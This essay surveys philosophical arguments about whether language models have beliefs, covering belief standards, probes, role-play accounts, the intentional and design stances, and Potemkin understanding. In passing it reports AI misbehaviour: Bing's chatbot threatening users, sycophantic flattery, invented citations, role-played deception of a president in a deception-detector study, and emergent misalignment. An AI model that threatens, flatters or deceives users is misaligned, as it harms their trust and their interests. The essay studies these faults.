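Alice's chatbot might believe that Burundi is south of Rwanda even if Dennett was wrong about what beliefs are. Inflationists have several arguments that don't depend on his theory. Some say we should presume that anything able to converse this well has a mind, unless we find evidence against it. Others start from the fact that chatbots answer questions, then work out what else must be true of anything that can. Still others look inside the model for a state that functions as a belief.

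### A presumption in favour of minds

Alice can't observe Bob's thoughts directly, which philosophers call the problem of other minds. But she knows she has thoughts, and she sees Bob talk and act much as she does. The best explanation is that he has thoughts too.

Grzankowski and colleagues extend this reasoning to chatbots. They quote the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who imagined a lifelong pen pal you had never seen. You could conclude that your pen pal had a mind without seeing them. If a machine could write equally good letters, Harnad thought, it would be arbitrary to deny it a mind merely because it was a machine. A chatbot's replies are coherent and cover many subjects, so Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that we should treat it as having a mind until we find a reason not to.

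They call such a reason a defeater. Someone who credits ELIZA with understanding after a few exchanges gets one when they learn how the program works. Critics of modern chatbots usually point to their strange mistakes or how developers train them, but Grzankowski and colleagues argue that neither rules out every kind of mental state.

*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) describes how researchers looked for cognition first in primates, birds and dolphins, then in bees and octopuses, and more recently in plants and slime moulds. If organisms so different from us can support cognition, perhaps a computer can too.

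Unlike a chatbot, though, an octopus that solves a puzzle hasn't studied millions of descriptions of people solving puzzles. Harnad's pen pal is convincing because it is hard to see how anyone without a mind could write those letters. But a language model learned to write by predicting human text, so it might sound like someone with beliefs whether or not it has any. That training is a better reason to withdraw the presumption than the fact that the model is a machine, which is a poor one.

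The presumption carries over better for knowledge than for experience. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that training on people's descriptions of their experiences plausibly explains everything a chatbot writes about its own experiences. It is harder to explain in the same way how a chatbot gives a correct route across Alice's invented continent.

### Beliefs that demand little

Grzankowski and colleagues make a similar distinction for a different reason. Their view, modest inflationism, applies to mental states that are "metaphysically undemanding", meaning that a thing needs relatively little to have them. Their main example is Fodor's account, on which a belief is an internal state with the right content and the effects such a belief normally has. The account doesn't require the believer to feel anything. Consciousness may require much more, such as emotional sensitivity and self-awareness,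 which are hard to establish even in clever animals. So they are willing to say that a chatbot knows, believes or wants something, but are much more cautious about saying that it feels anything.

They also treat ordinary speech as evidence about what words like "belief" mean. Biologists who wanted to define plants scientifically had to start from the things people already called plants. They could correct people about kelp, which isn't a plant, but they would have needed a very good reason to adopt a definition that excluded half the things in a garden. Likewise, if people readily say that chatbots believe things, anyone whose theory of belief excludes chatbots needs to explain why.

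Fodor's account might be wrong about human belief. Grzankowski and colleagues say only that it is plausible, and that if a chatbot meets its conditions, we may say that it has beliefs, provided we make clear which sense we intend. One objection is that this makes their claim trivial, because if "belief" just means "whatever meets Fodor's conditions", then anything that meets them has beliefs by definition.

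They reply that the conditions aren't arbitrary. Even if human belief involves more, they say, the conditions pick out a real, simpler kind of mental state, which they call F-belief after Fodor. This does save the claim from triviality, because research could show that a particular model has no F-beliefs. But they mostly assert, rather than show, that an F-belief is "genuinely mental". A deflationist could agree that a model contains a state with the right content and effects and still refuse to call it mental. The example of plants can also help the deflationist, since chatbots may resemble believers without being believers, just as kelp resembles a plant without being one.

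### From answering a question to having a mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025) take a much bolder view in *Going Whole Hog*. They argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with humans. They think it knows, believes and wants things, and that it makes plans and acts on them.

They begin with what they regard as a simple observation: if you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and gives the right answer. They then argue that some mental states imply others. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean. Anything that reliably answers varied questions about a topic knows things about that topic, and anything that knows things believes them. Answering is also an action, so anything that answers has intentions, and therefore goals. By this reasoning, if Alice's chatbot understands and reliably answers her varied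 questions about Burundi, it has beliefs about Burundi and at least one goal in replying to her.

Cappelen and Dever treat each of these links as a reasonable inference that strong contrary evidence could block, not as true by definition. Similarly, we assume that a person who acts had some intention unless we learn otherwise. Cappelen and Dever also leave consciousness out of the book, partly because they doubt that the word refers to any one thing.

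Cappelen and Dever spend much of their book answering sceptics. A common objection is that ChatGPT is "just autocomplete". They compare this to saying that Michael Jordan is just a basketball player, or that a hundred-dollar bill is just linen and cotton. The description may be true, but the word "just" adds a claim that nobody has defended. Other sceptics name something ChatGPT lacks, such as a body or a connection between its words and the world. In each case Cappelen and Dever argue either that ChatGPT has it or that a mind doesn't need it.

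The argument depends heavily on its first step, the claim that the chatbot understands the question. A deflationist will say that this is the point in dispute. Cappelen and Dever answer that we discover other people's minds by watching and listening, without examining their neurons or settling on a theory of mind, and they see no reason to treat chatbots differently. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), a response to their book, agrees that traditional philosophical theories contain anthropomorphic assumptions, but holds that people's judgments about chatbots reflect such assumptions too. If so, "it understood my question" is hardly a neutral observation. Some of ELIZA's users would also have said that the program understood them.

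The word "understands" may also change its meaning halfway through. If it means only that the chatbot responds appropriately, the observation is correct, but it doesn't show that the chatbot has internal states that represent what the words mean. If it means that the chatbot has those states, Alice can't see this just by reading the reply. We learned the links between mental states from people, in whom good answers and the right internal states nearly always occur together, but we are still trying to find out whether they do in a chatbot.

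The argument is more effective against people who grant chatbots some mental states but not others. Frankish credits chatbots with millions of beliefs but denies that they want to inform anybody. He therefore has to explain how a chatbot can answer Alice's question without doing what people do when they answer one. He tries to explain this with his chat game. Without some such explanation, it is hard to accept some of these mental states and reject the rest.

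### Looking for a belief inside the model

A more cautious approach is to set conditions for an internal state to count as a belief before looking for states that meet them. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four such conditions in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*.

They look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what someone believes work badly on chatbots. With people, one way is to pay for honest forecasts. Suppose Bob announces a probability x that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Alice pays him 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is and 1 − x² dollars if it isn't. If his real degree of belief is p, he expects to receive

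p × [1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − x²]

Bob's expected payoff is highest when x, the probability he states, equals p, his actual confidence, so he does best by being honest. If he is 70% sure and says so, he expects 79 cents. If he pretends to be certain, he gets either a dollar or nothing, and expects only 70 cents. A chatbot can't collect the money and might not care about it if it could. But researchers with access to a model's weights can read and alter its internal states far more precisely than anyone can read or alter Bob's brain.

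Suppose researchers think they have found the internal state in which a model marks "Burundi is south of Rwanda" as true. Herrmann and Levinstein's first condition is *accuracy*. The state should usually mark sentences correctly on subjects where the model ought to know the answer, so it should mark this sentence as true and "Burundi is north of Rwanda" as false. It doesn't have to be right about free will or string theory. We would make the same allowance for a stranger whose language we were learning, and would start with sentences about the chairs in the room rather than monetary policy.

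Accuracy alone doesn't show that a state tracks truth, because other properties coincide with truth on settled questions. A state that marked sentences as "easy to confirm online" or "believed by most Westerners" would also classify the sentence about Burundi correctly.

The next condition is *coherence*. "Rwanda is north of Burundi" means the same as "Burundi is south of Rwanda", so it should get the same verdict, while "Burundi is not south of Rwanda" should get the opposite one. If the model has degrees of belief, they should roughly obey the rules of probability. A model that gives a sentence a probability of 0.9 should give its negation about 0.1. The method should also work on combinations, such as "Burundi is south of Rwanda and Proust was French". Some early probes failed this condition. On one set of common facts, their accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once Levinstein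 and Herrmann added negated sentences.

*Uniformity* requires the model to mark truth in the same way across subjects. A method that detects whether the model treats "Burundi is south of Rwanda" as true should also work for "Seven is larger than two". Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence against uniformity, since the internal marker of truth sometimes seems to differ even between affirmative and negative sentences about cities. They admit that the condition is partly for researchers' convenience, because a uniform marker would let researchers find out what a model believes about subjects where they don't know the answer. So a model that fails this condition might still have piecemeal beliefs, which would be harder to find.

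Finally, *use* requires the model to rely on the state when it produces text. Suppose the researchers alter the state so that it marks "Burundi is south of Rwanda" as false, and Alice then asks which way to drive from Rwanda to Burundi. If the model now sends her north, it was using the state. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that has to choose the cheaper of two record players, priced at $50 and $75. If researchers reverse its belief that 75 is bigger than 50, it should recommend the $75 one "because it is cheaper". This would be better evidence than a reply that merely got worse, because the mistake is the one a person with that false belief would make.

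A state can meet each condition more or less fully, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open the possibility that no state in any language model meets the conditions well enough. If so, they think it would probably not be very helpful to say that models have beliefs.

### What different theories of belief require

Not every philosopher would accept those four conditions. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (a 2024 preprint, published in a journal in 2026), Goldstein and Levinstein therefore check whether a language model meets the requirements of each of the main existing theories. The table sets out five kinds of theory, using the belief that Burundi is south of Rwanda as an example.

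| Theory | What it requires | Could a language model meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretationist | Behaviour best explained by this belief together with others and with desires | Agents come closer than simple chatbots, but answers that change with the wording count against both |
| Representationalist | An internal state with this content that guides behaviour as a belief would | Plausibly, and researchers can test it by altering the state |
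| Informational | An internal state that carries information about where Burundi is | Yes, but a thermometer carries information too |
| Conceptual-role | A state connected by inference to others, such as "Rwanda is north of Burundi" | Partly, depending on how reliably the model draws the inferences |
| Historical or teleological | A state that exists because tracking such facts was useful in the past | Yes, if training counts as a kind of selection and rewarded tracking facts |

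Informational, conceptual-role and historical theories are mainly theories of what makes a state represent one thing and not another. According to an informational theory, a state represents the world by carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. According to a conceptual-role theory, what a state represents depends on how it relates to other states. According to a historical theory, a toad's brain state represents small, dark, moving things because toads that responded to such things caught more flies. Training differs from evolution because it adjusts a model's weights in the direction of fewer errors, while mutations are random. Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference doesn't matter, because both processes keep what works.

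They conclude that language models do represent the world. Some of their evidence comes from probes, and some from tests of what models can do with a few examples. In one test, researchers gave GPT-3 grids of zeros containing a single 1 and showed it how to describe the position of the 1. Even when the examples covered only north and east, GPT-3 could describe positions in the south and west. It seems to have learned from text how the directions relate to one another, and a system needs that knowledge to grasp where Burundi is.

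Goldstein and Levinstein also use these theories to answer Bender and Koller's octopus argument. They are unsure whether the octopus can represent a catapult, but they point out that it could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, much as scientists do about things too small to see. A state can also represent something that didn't cause it. A falling barometer represents a coming storm, for example, but low pressure causes both.

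Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that models have beliefs and desires, because these have to guide action as well as represent things. The best evidence comes from coding agents, which break a task into steps, test their work and change the plan when something fails. But users set these agents' goals, and an agent may start its next session with no memory of the last one. Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious problem, because a slight change in the wording of a question can change a model's answer, and beliefs should be more stable than that.

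They suggest two replies. Each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs, so that a chatbot that says "south" on Monday and "north" on Tuesday would be two believers who disagree. The inconsistency would then not rule out beliefs, but Alice would have little reason to rely on one of them the next day. Alternatively, the model might have stable beliefs and sometimes say things it doesn't believe, perhaps to please the user. Without an independent way to find out what the model believes, this reply could explain away any inconsistency, so it needs the kind of internal evidence that Herrmann and Levinstein describe.

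### How much depends on the theory

Suppose everyone agreed on the facts about one model. It usually answers that Burundi is south of Rwanda, it has an internal state that correlates with this answer, and altering the state alters the answer. But when the question is phrased oddly, it sometimes answers "north". A follower of Fodor could say that the model has the belief and that the odd phrasing interferes with it. A follower of Dennett would ask how often this happens. Someone with a historical theory would ask what use the state had during training. Searle would deny that the model believes anything, on the grounds that it only runs a program.

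Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the disputes about these systems to deep disagreements of this kind about the nature of language and cognition. More experiments won't necessarily settle them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) presents a way to test whether a model's different outputs fit a single underlying set of beliefs. It finds that talk of beliefs can be useful, but says a sceptic could accept all its results and still deny that the model believes anything.

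The evidence matters whichever theory of belief we choose. If a model's answers about Africa were chaotic and nothing inside it was related to where countries are, it would not count as having beliefs about African geography under any of the five theories in the table. A deflationist who rejects all five should say which theory of belief is better and check that it doesn't also exclude people or animals that clearly have beliefs.

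### Is the standard too low?

One worry about inflationism is that it attributes beliefs to too many things. Goldstein and Levinstein admit that a Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner, may meet some of their conditions to some degree, but they reply that language models meet them to a much higher degree. A Roomba may carry information about where the walls are, but it can't use that information to answer a question or correct somebody else's mistake. This is a good reply if belief comes in degrees. It also makes "models have beliefs" a less dramatic claim than it sounds, since the interesting question becomes how many features of human belief a model has.

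Grzankowski and colleagues point out that the standard for belief can also be too high. People usually feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against something they believe. If a theory made this discomfort part of what belief is, a chatbot that felt nothing would have no beliefs, but neither would a person who felt no discomfort when she changed her mind. To choose a standard, we have to decide which features of human belief are essential to belief and which only happen to accompany it in humans.

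The philosopher Grace Helton has proposed that a believer must be able to revise a belief in response to strong contrary evidence, and this ability does seem essential. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a chatbot can revise what it represents within a conversation, for example when Alice tells it about a new border, even though its weights stay fixed while they talk. They suggest that on Helton's view a model could have beliefs that are active during a conversation even if what its weights store doesn't count as belief.

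Another worry is that a belief isn't the same as understanding. Suppose Bob has memorised "Burundi is south of Rwanda" for a quiz. He believes it, but he can't say which way to travel from Burundi to Rwanda, or what would change if the two countries swapped places. Few people would say he understood the geography. A model could have an equally isolated belief.

An inflationist can reply that Bob needs more of what he already has. He would understand the region better if his belief were connected to others, so that he could work out new routes and notice when a claim about the border didn't fit. Goldstein and Levinstein compare their conditions to the three grades of understanding in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz. A state that carries information and has the right structure roughly matches the lowest grade, having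 a concept. Reasoning in the way people ordinarily do roughly matches the highest, finding a compact rule that connects many facts. A model can therefore have a limited understanding of a subject, and might understand arithmetic better than central Africa.

This reply doesn't address understanding in the sense of a conscious experience of grasping something, and modest inflationists don't claim that it does. Even Cappelen and Dever, who think that ChatGPT understands our questions in the same literal sense that we do, make no claim about whether it has any conscious experience when we ask it one.

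## Whether treating a model as a rational agent predicts its behaviour

Dennett thought that anyone could take the intentional stance towards anything, but that only successful predictions could justify it. Researchers can therefore test the stance on a chatbot by attributing beliefs and desires to the chatbot, working out what it should do next and checking whether it does. Frankish's conversation about Balzac was a short and friendly test of this kind. Harder tests have given mixed results, partly because it is unclear what the beliefs should be attributed to.

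### The model, the conversation or the character

Suppose a chatbot tells Alice that Burundi is south of Rwanda. In a separate conversation, Bob asks the same chatbot to play a medieval monk, and the monk says he has never heard of either country. Both replies come from the same weights, so the model seems to contradict itself if we attribute the beliefs to the model itself. There is no contradiction if we attribute them to the characters instead, because the assistant character that answered Alice knows some geography and the monk doesn't.

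In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) recommend describing a chatbot's behaviour in terms of the character it plays. The hidden preface to a conversation describes a helpful assistant, and the model continues the text as such an assistant would. This character has beliefs in roughly the sense that Hamlet does, and we can use them to predict what the chatbot will say next without claiming that the model itself believes anything.

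This works even when the chatbot is wrong. A chatbot whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and which can't look anything up, will probably say that France, the 2018 winners, are the champions, because a well-informed person would have said so when its training ended. The account also covers stranger behaviour. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users and told one that it loved him. The training text contains many rejected lovers and rogue computers, and a long conversation can lead a model to play one of those parts.

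A chatbot, though, doesn't settle on one character in advance the way an actor with a script does. Shanahan and colleagues compare it to a performer in improvised theatre, and illustrate the difference with the game of twenty questions. Alice asks the chatbot to think of an object, asks her questions and gives up. The chatbot then names an object that fits all its answers. If she has it regenerate that last reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. A person who had thought of a banana would say "banana" both times. So it would have been a mistake to predict the chatbot's answers by assuming it had a particular object in mind, even though every answer was consistent with that. A developer can fix this by letting the chatbot write the object down in hidden notes, which many current systems could do.

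Shanahan and colleagues call the model and its sampling code a simulator and deny that the simulator has any beliefs or goals of its own. They were writing about models without fine-tuning, and said it was unclear how fine-tuning would affect their account. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later account that includes fine-tuning, in which pretraining teaches a model many personas and the later stages of training select and refine one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, the Assistant is much more stable than a character that exists only because of a preface, and what Alice learns about it in one conversation should help her predict its behaviour in the next.

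The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and that each is a virtual entity tied to the thread of one conversation. He rejects the view that we are talking to the abstract model or the hardware. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), a blog post, goes further and calls the search for the entity's physical location futile.

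If every conversation has its own believer, however, a new one appears whenever Alice opens a chat window and vanishes when she closes it, even though the underlying system persists. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) considers attributing a single mind to a model's persona across all its conversations. That mind could believe one thing while talking to Alice and the opposite while talking to Bob. The paper compares the conversations to branches from one starting point, and finds such conflicting beliefs no stranger than a person believing different things at different times.

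Whether we should attribute beliefs to a single conversation or to the model as a whole can depend on what we want to predict. To predict the chatbot's next reply to Alice, we should consider everything she has told it, so it makes sense to attribute beliefs to that conversation. To predict what it will tell Bob tomorrow, we can rely only on what all its conversations share. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, by Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder, suggests a way to measure the difference. They let a model reason for a while, split the conversation into several copies, and compared the beliefs that each copy's answers implied. Beliefs changed substantially during the reasoning, so a conversation can have a belief that the model would not have shown at the start.

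### When the context changes the belief

If Bob wants to stay dry and takes an umbrella, he probably believes it will rain. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that knowing any two of someone's beliefs, desires and actions helps us infer the third. They accept Dennett's criterion and think we use it successfully all the time. For example, a programmer may realise that Gemini, Google's chatbot, thinks a project uses one piece of software when it uses another, correct it in the prompt and get better code.

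But the method is harder to use on a chatbot than on an animal. We can be fairly sure that a mouse wants food and wants to avoid cats, so we can infer what it believes from how it moves. With a chatbot we often have to guess both its desires and its beliefs, and many combinations fit the same replies. If a chatbot only talks, we also have no actions to compare with its words. When Bob says that the ice is safe but walks around the pond, we trust his action over his words. When a chatbot makes two contradictory statements, neither is obviously the sincere one. Smith and colleagues suggest that systems which act, such as coding agents, may be easier to interpret.

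The context can also change what a chatbot seems to believe. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its hidden instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then said it was Qwen, and they had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise without strong contrary evidence or something close to a trick. In other tests, they gave it a fictional role, such as a secret agent hiding a security breach from the president. When they told it to stop role-playing and describe itself, it almost always went back to saying it was Gemini.

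Smith and colleagues conclude that the instructions about Qwen probably changed the model's belief about itself, while the secret agent was only a role. They doubt that Gemini was simply obeying its instructions in both cases, because telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. Before the follow-up question, the chatbot says something false about who it is in both cases, so one false statement is not enough to tell a changed belief from a performance.

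Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that many of the performances models give as historical characters are shallow. They had models play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. One figure was Charles Darwin, who would have accepted that an invisible ether carries light. They used probes to measure how far the characters' false beliefs moved towards the model's internal marker for truth, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. They also presented a false claim as the model's own statement, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded how often the model stood by it. Finally, they checked whether the model reasoned from the claim when answering another question.

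| Change to Llama 3.3 70B | Shift towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly much more widely. Sturgeon and colleagues tested a model with this problem on a different set of falsehoods, many about historical atrocities, so its results aren't strictly comparable with the others.

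The lightly trained models gave their character's name and background correctly about 98% of the time, but abandoned most of the character's false beliefs as soon as someone questioned them. Someone who assumed such a model held Darwin's beliefs would predict its first answers well but would do badly once it was questioned. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may be tracking something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. A model might also back down because it tends to agree with people, regardless of what it represents as true. Still, the deeper training changed both measures, so how a model acquired a role helps predict how long the role will last.

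### An invented citation and a flattering answer

An alternative to the intentional stance is the design stance, which predicts a chatbot's behaviour from how its developers trained it. Each stance predicts better in some cases, as two familiar faults show.

Suppose Alice asks a chatbot for a book on the history of Burundi's borders, and it gives her the author, title, publisher and year of a book that doesn't exist. Taking the intentional stance, she might say the chatbot believes the book exists. This predicts that it will name the same book if she asks again in a new conversation, but often it won't. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot's answers vary a great deal from one sample to the next when it is making things up, and stay much the same when its weights contain definite but false information, as with the World Cup.

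Alice could instead say that the chatbot is bluffing, like a student who would rather guess than leave a blank. This is a better explanation because it leads her to expect the details to change. But it also implies that the chatbot knows it is guessing and would admit it if she promised not to mind, which may not be true. The design stance gives her a safer prediction. Training rewarded the model for text that resembles real citations, so on an obscure subject it will tend to produce a correctly formatted citation with a plausible title and a suitable publisher. Alice still needs the intentional stance to predict that the invented book will be about Burundi's borders.

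Chatbots tend to agree with users' opinions, a habit researchers call sycophancy. For example, a chatbot might praise a poem when Alice says she wrote it and is proud of it, but agree with Bob when he submits the same poem and says he found it dreadful. From the design stance, chatbots do this because people rated agreeable replies highly and training made such replies more common. This explanation also suggests how to reduce sycophancy. Smith and colleagues think developers can probably deal with it by measuring it and adjusting the later stages of training.

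But knowing that training favoured agreeable replies isn't enough to predict what the chatbot will say to Alice. We need to suppose that it has worked out what she thinks of her poem and wants to please her. Then we can predict that it will praise the poem even if she only hints at her pride, and that it will become more critical if she says she is sick of compliments. Many wordings lead to the same reply because they reveal the same opinion, much as Mrs Gardner's husband could have taken many routes to dinner.

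The intentional stance therefore predicts the content of the flattery better, but the design stance is needed to predict which chatbots will flatter and what would stop them. Alice needs both to decide whether to trust the praise. She can infer from the intentional stance that the reply depends on what she seems to want, and from the design stance that even repeated pleading for honesty may not undo the training, so she would do better to hide that she wrote the poem.

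### One belief and sixteen questions

A few well-chosen examples can favour either stance. Smolin and Wilder ran a much larger test of whether a single belief predicts a model's other answers, using cases from three areas. The model read a patient's details and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. It read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify a secret enemy, and judged whether a certain player was the werewolf. It also predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would give the higher result.

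They took 500 cases in each area and asked 16 different questions about each case. Some asked for a probability. Others asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient, or whether to accept a bet at certain odds. If the model has a degree of belief about each case, one number *z* between 0 and 1 should predict all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision, Smolin and Wilder assumed that

logit P(yes) = a + b × logit(z)

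where logit(p) is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). The numbers *a* and *b* belong to the question, not to the case. Together they fix the degree of belief at which the model becomes more likely to say yes than no, and *b* also fixes how sharply it switches. With invented values of a = 1.4 and b = 2, the switch comes at a belief of about 33%. A model that is 60% sure of kidney disease would then recommend a test about 90% of the time, and one that is 10% sure would do so about 5% of the time.

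Smolin and Wilder estimated *z*, a single number for each case, from some of a model's answers and used it to predict answers they had held back. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. They stayed accurate when the held-back questions were of a new kind or came from a new area. For weaker models, the predictions were much worse. Using two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions, which is hard to explain if each answer depended on a separate quirk of the question.

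This is the best evidence so far that the intentional stance predicts how current chatbots behave. It improves on Frankish's conversation because the researchers fixed the rules of prediction in advance. Many of the questions also specified what counted as a good outcome, which avoids the difficulty about desires. But that means the evidence doesn't show that we can work out what a chatbot wants when nobody has told it what to aim for.

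The test also measures consistency, not truth or depth. A model that was confidently wrong about every patient could still do well. So could a simple medical calculator with 16 different displays, though few people would say it understood how kidneys work. But someone would have to build the calculator for that one purpose, while the language models gave consistent answers about patients, liars and survey results. We have no simpler way to predict all of those answers.

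### The argument from failure

Sceptics tend to look for places where the predictions fail. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the robustness strategy, and compare it to the reasoning of a tutor whose best arithmetic student does no better than chance on another teacher's test. The tutor begins to suspect that the student memorised the answers or cheated. Applied to a chatbot, the argument has three steps:

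1. If a model has a certain ability, it should succeed at every kind of task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails at one of those tasks.
3. We should therefore be less confident that it has the ability, because the ability no longer best explains its successes.

We can conclude only that we should lower our confidence, and how much depends on whether something else could have caused the failure.

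Chatbots' well-known failure in 2024 to count the r's in "strawberry" is weak evidence against treating a model as a rational agent, because the model may have no direct access to the letters. A follower of Dennett can account for this by treating the chatbot as a rational agent with limited information about spelling. It should then struggle with other questions about letters and do better if a user puts spaces between the letters of a word. Many chatbots can now avoid this problem by writing and running a short program that counts the letters.

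Models' answers to an altered riddle are harder to predict by treating them as rational agents. In the original, a father dies in a car crash, and a surgeon refuses to operate on his injured son, saying "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In 2024 Riley Goodside showed that chatbots gave the same answer to versions where it made no sense, such as one stressing that the surgeon was a man. Grzankowski and colleagues reported in June 2025 that models still made the mistake, even when the riddle said that the parent who died was the mother. Limited perception doesn't explain this, because the riddle stated all the information in plain words. The design stance predicts the mistake better, because training had strongly linked that story with that answer.

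Small changes also lead models to make mistakes in tests of whether they can track what people believe. In a standard version, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and Sam, who can't see inside, reads the label. She should think the bag contains chocolate. In 2023 Tomer Ullman told GPT-3.5 that the bag was transparent, and the model still predicted that Sam would believe the label. Someone who understood why Sam was mistaken in the first version should have noticed that she could now see the popcorn.

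None of these reports covers a model released in 2026, so they don't show whether current chatbots make the same mistakes. A new model's correct answers to the published versions wouldn't settle much either, because its training text may include the riddle, the bag and long discussions of both. Grzankowski and colleagues add that it is hard to say how new a test has to be. Changing Sam's name is clearly not enough, but an unfamiliar situation with several people who believe different things might be. People also do better on problems that resemble ones they have practised, so relying partly on familiar examples is compatible with understanding.

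### Potemkin understanding

Any single odd failure can look like an accident, so Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for a general pattern of failures that people would not show. They named the pattern after Potemkin villages, which were supposedly only façades.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. A teacher can't check everything a student might think about haiku, but a student who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every example wrong in the same way. A few good questions are therefore enough to rule out all the usual misunderstandings. A set of questions that does this is called a keystone. Let an interpretation *f* be a rule that marks every possible example of a concept as valid or invalid, and let *f*\* be the correct one.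 A set of questions *S* is a keystone if *f*\* is the only interpretation a human might have that gives the correct answers on all of *S*, and if no smaller set would do.

A model may have misunderstandings that no human would have. It could then answer every question in the keystone set correctly and still be wrong about the concept elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, then wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and afterwards recognised that they didn't.

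"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to say whether examples fitted the concept, write an example of their own or edit one so that it did or didn't fit. The average "potemkin rate", which measures failure on these tasks after a correct definition, was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for writing and 0.40 for editing.

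Guessing on the classifying task would be right half the time, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to make guessing score 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means the models were wrong about 27% of the time, not 55%. The figures for writing and editing are closer to the actual error rates. Claude 3.5 failed to write a suitable example in 23% of cases, and Qwen2-VL in 62%.

The researchers also tested whether the models agreed with themselves. A model wrote an example that was supposed to fit or not fit a concept, and later judged it without being told where it came from. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64, Claude 3.5 scored 0.61, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04 and o3-mini scored 0.03. In another test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them and then graded the answers. One model correctly answered that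 two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers were third cousins, and then marked its own answer wrong. The average score was 0.62, again on a scale where 1 is guessing, and o3-mini scored 0.66 despite being almost perfectly consistent on the first test.

Mancoridis and colleagues call that 0.62 a lower bound, because a model that wrongly rejects a good answer has also shown a misunderstanding, and one that accepts its own bad answers goes undetected. This assumes that every such mistake shows a misunderstanding, but people who understand family trees also make slips when they count generations. The study's only comparison with people was a set of examples of model mistakes that seemed inhuman. It didn't give people the same tasks, so we don't know what rate they would have scored.

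Even so, the results count against one common use of the intentional stance. If Bob can explain what a haiku is, we predict that he can recognise one, and we are usually right. The same prediction failed often enough to matter with these models. Requiring them to classify some examples correctly, as well as define the concept, made their later answers only modestly more reliable. All seven models were released by early 2025. Newer ones may do much better, but confirming that would require testing their use of a concept separately from their explanation of it.

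### Competence and performance

Defenders of the models reply that a failure doesn't always show a lack of ability. Linguists distinguish competence, or underlying ability, from performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion. A student may perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite having it because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models readily suspect that a model succeeded without competence, but seldom consider whether it failed despite having it.

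Millière and Rathkopf call this "auxiliary oversight" and count it as a form of anthropocentric bias, an unjustified reliance on human standards. They illustrate it with letter puzzles, such as what MNO should become if ABC becomes ABE. Models did well at these but got worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Some took this as proof that models couldn't reason by analogy. Others replied that the shuffled version also requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which models did badly unless they could run a program.

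Too little computation can also hide an ability. An experimental model that could repeat its internal calculations had to fill the blank in a sentence about somebody making lamps from glow sticks and jars, who "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". It chose "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. Different procedures inside a model can interfere with each other too. Small models that learn a general method for a kind of addition may go on making mistakes until training removes the answers they memorised earlier. In Kouwenhoven and colleagues' 2026 study of false-belief tests, which van Duijn and colleagues cite, a model that couldn't answer in the required format could still show the ability in the probabilities it gave to different completions.

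Millière and Rathkopf call dismissing a method because people don't use it "mechanistic chauvinism". One could object that we have only humans to compare models with, since they are our only certain example of a creature that thinks in language. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from human abilities, but deny that every detail of how humans do something is a condition for doing it at all.

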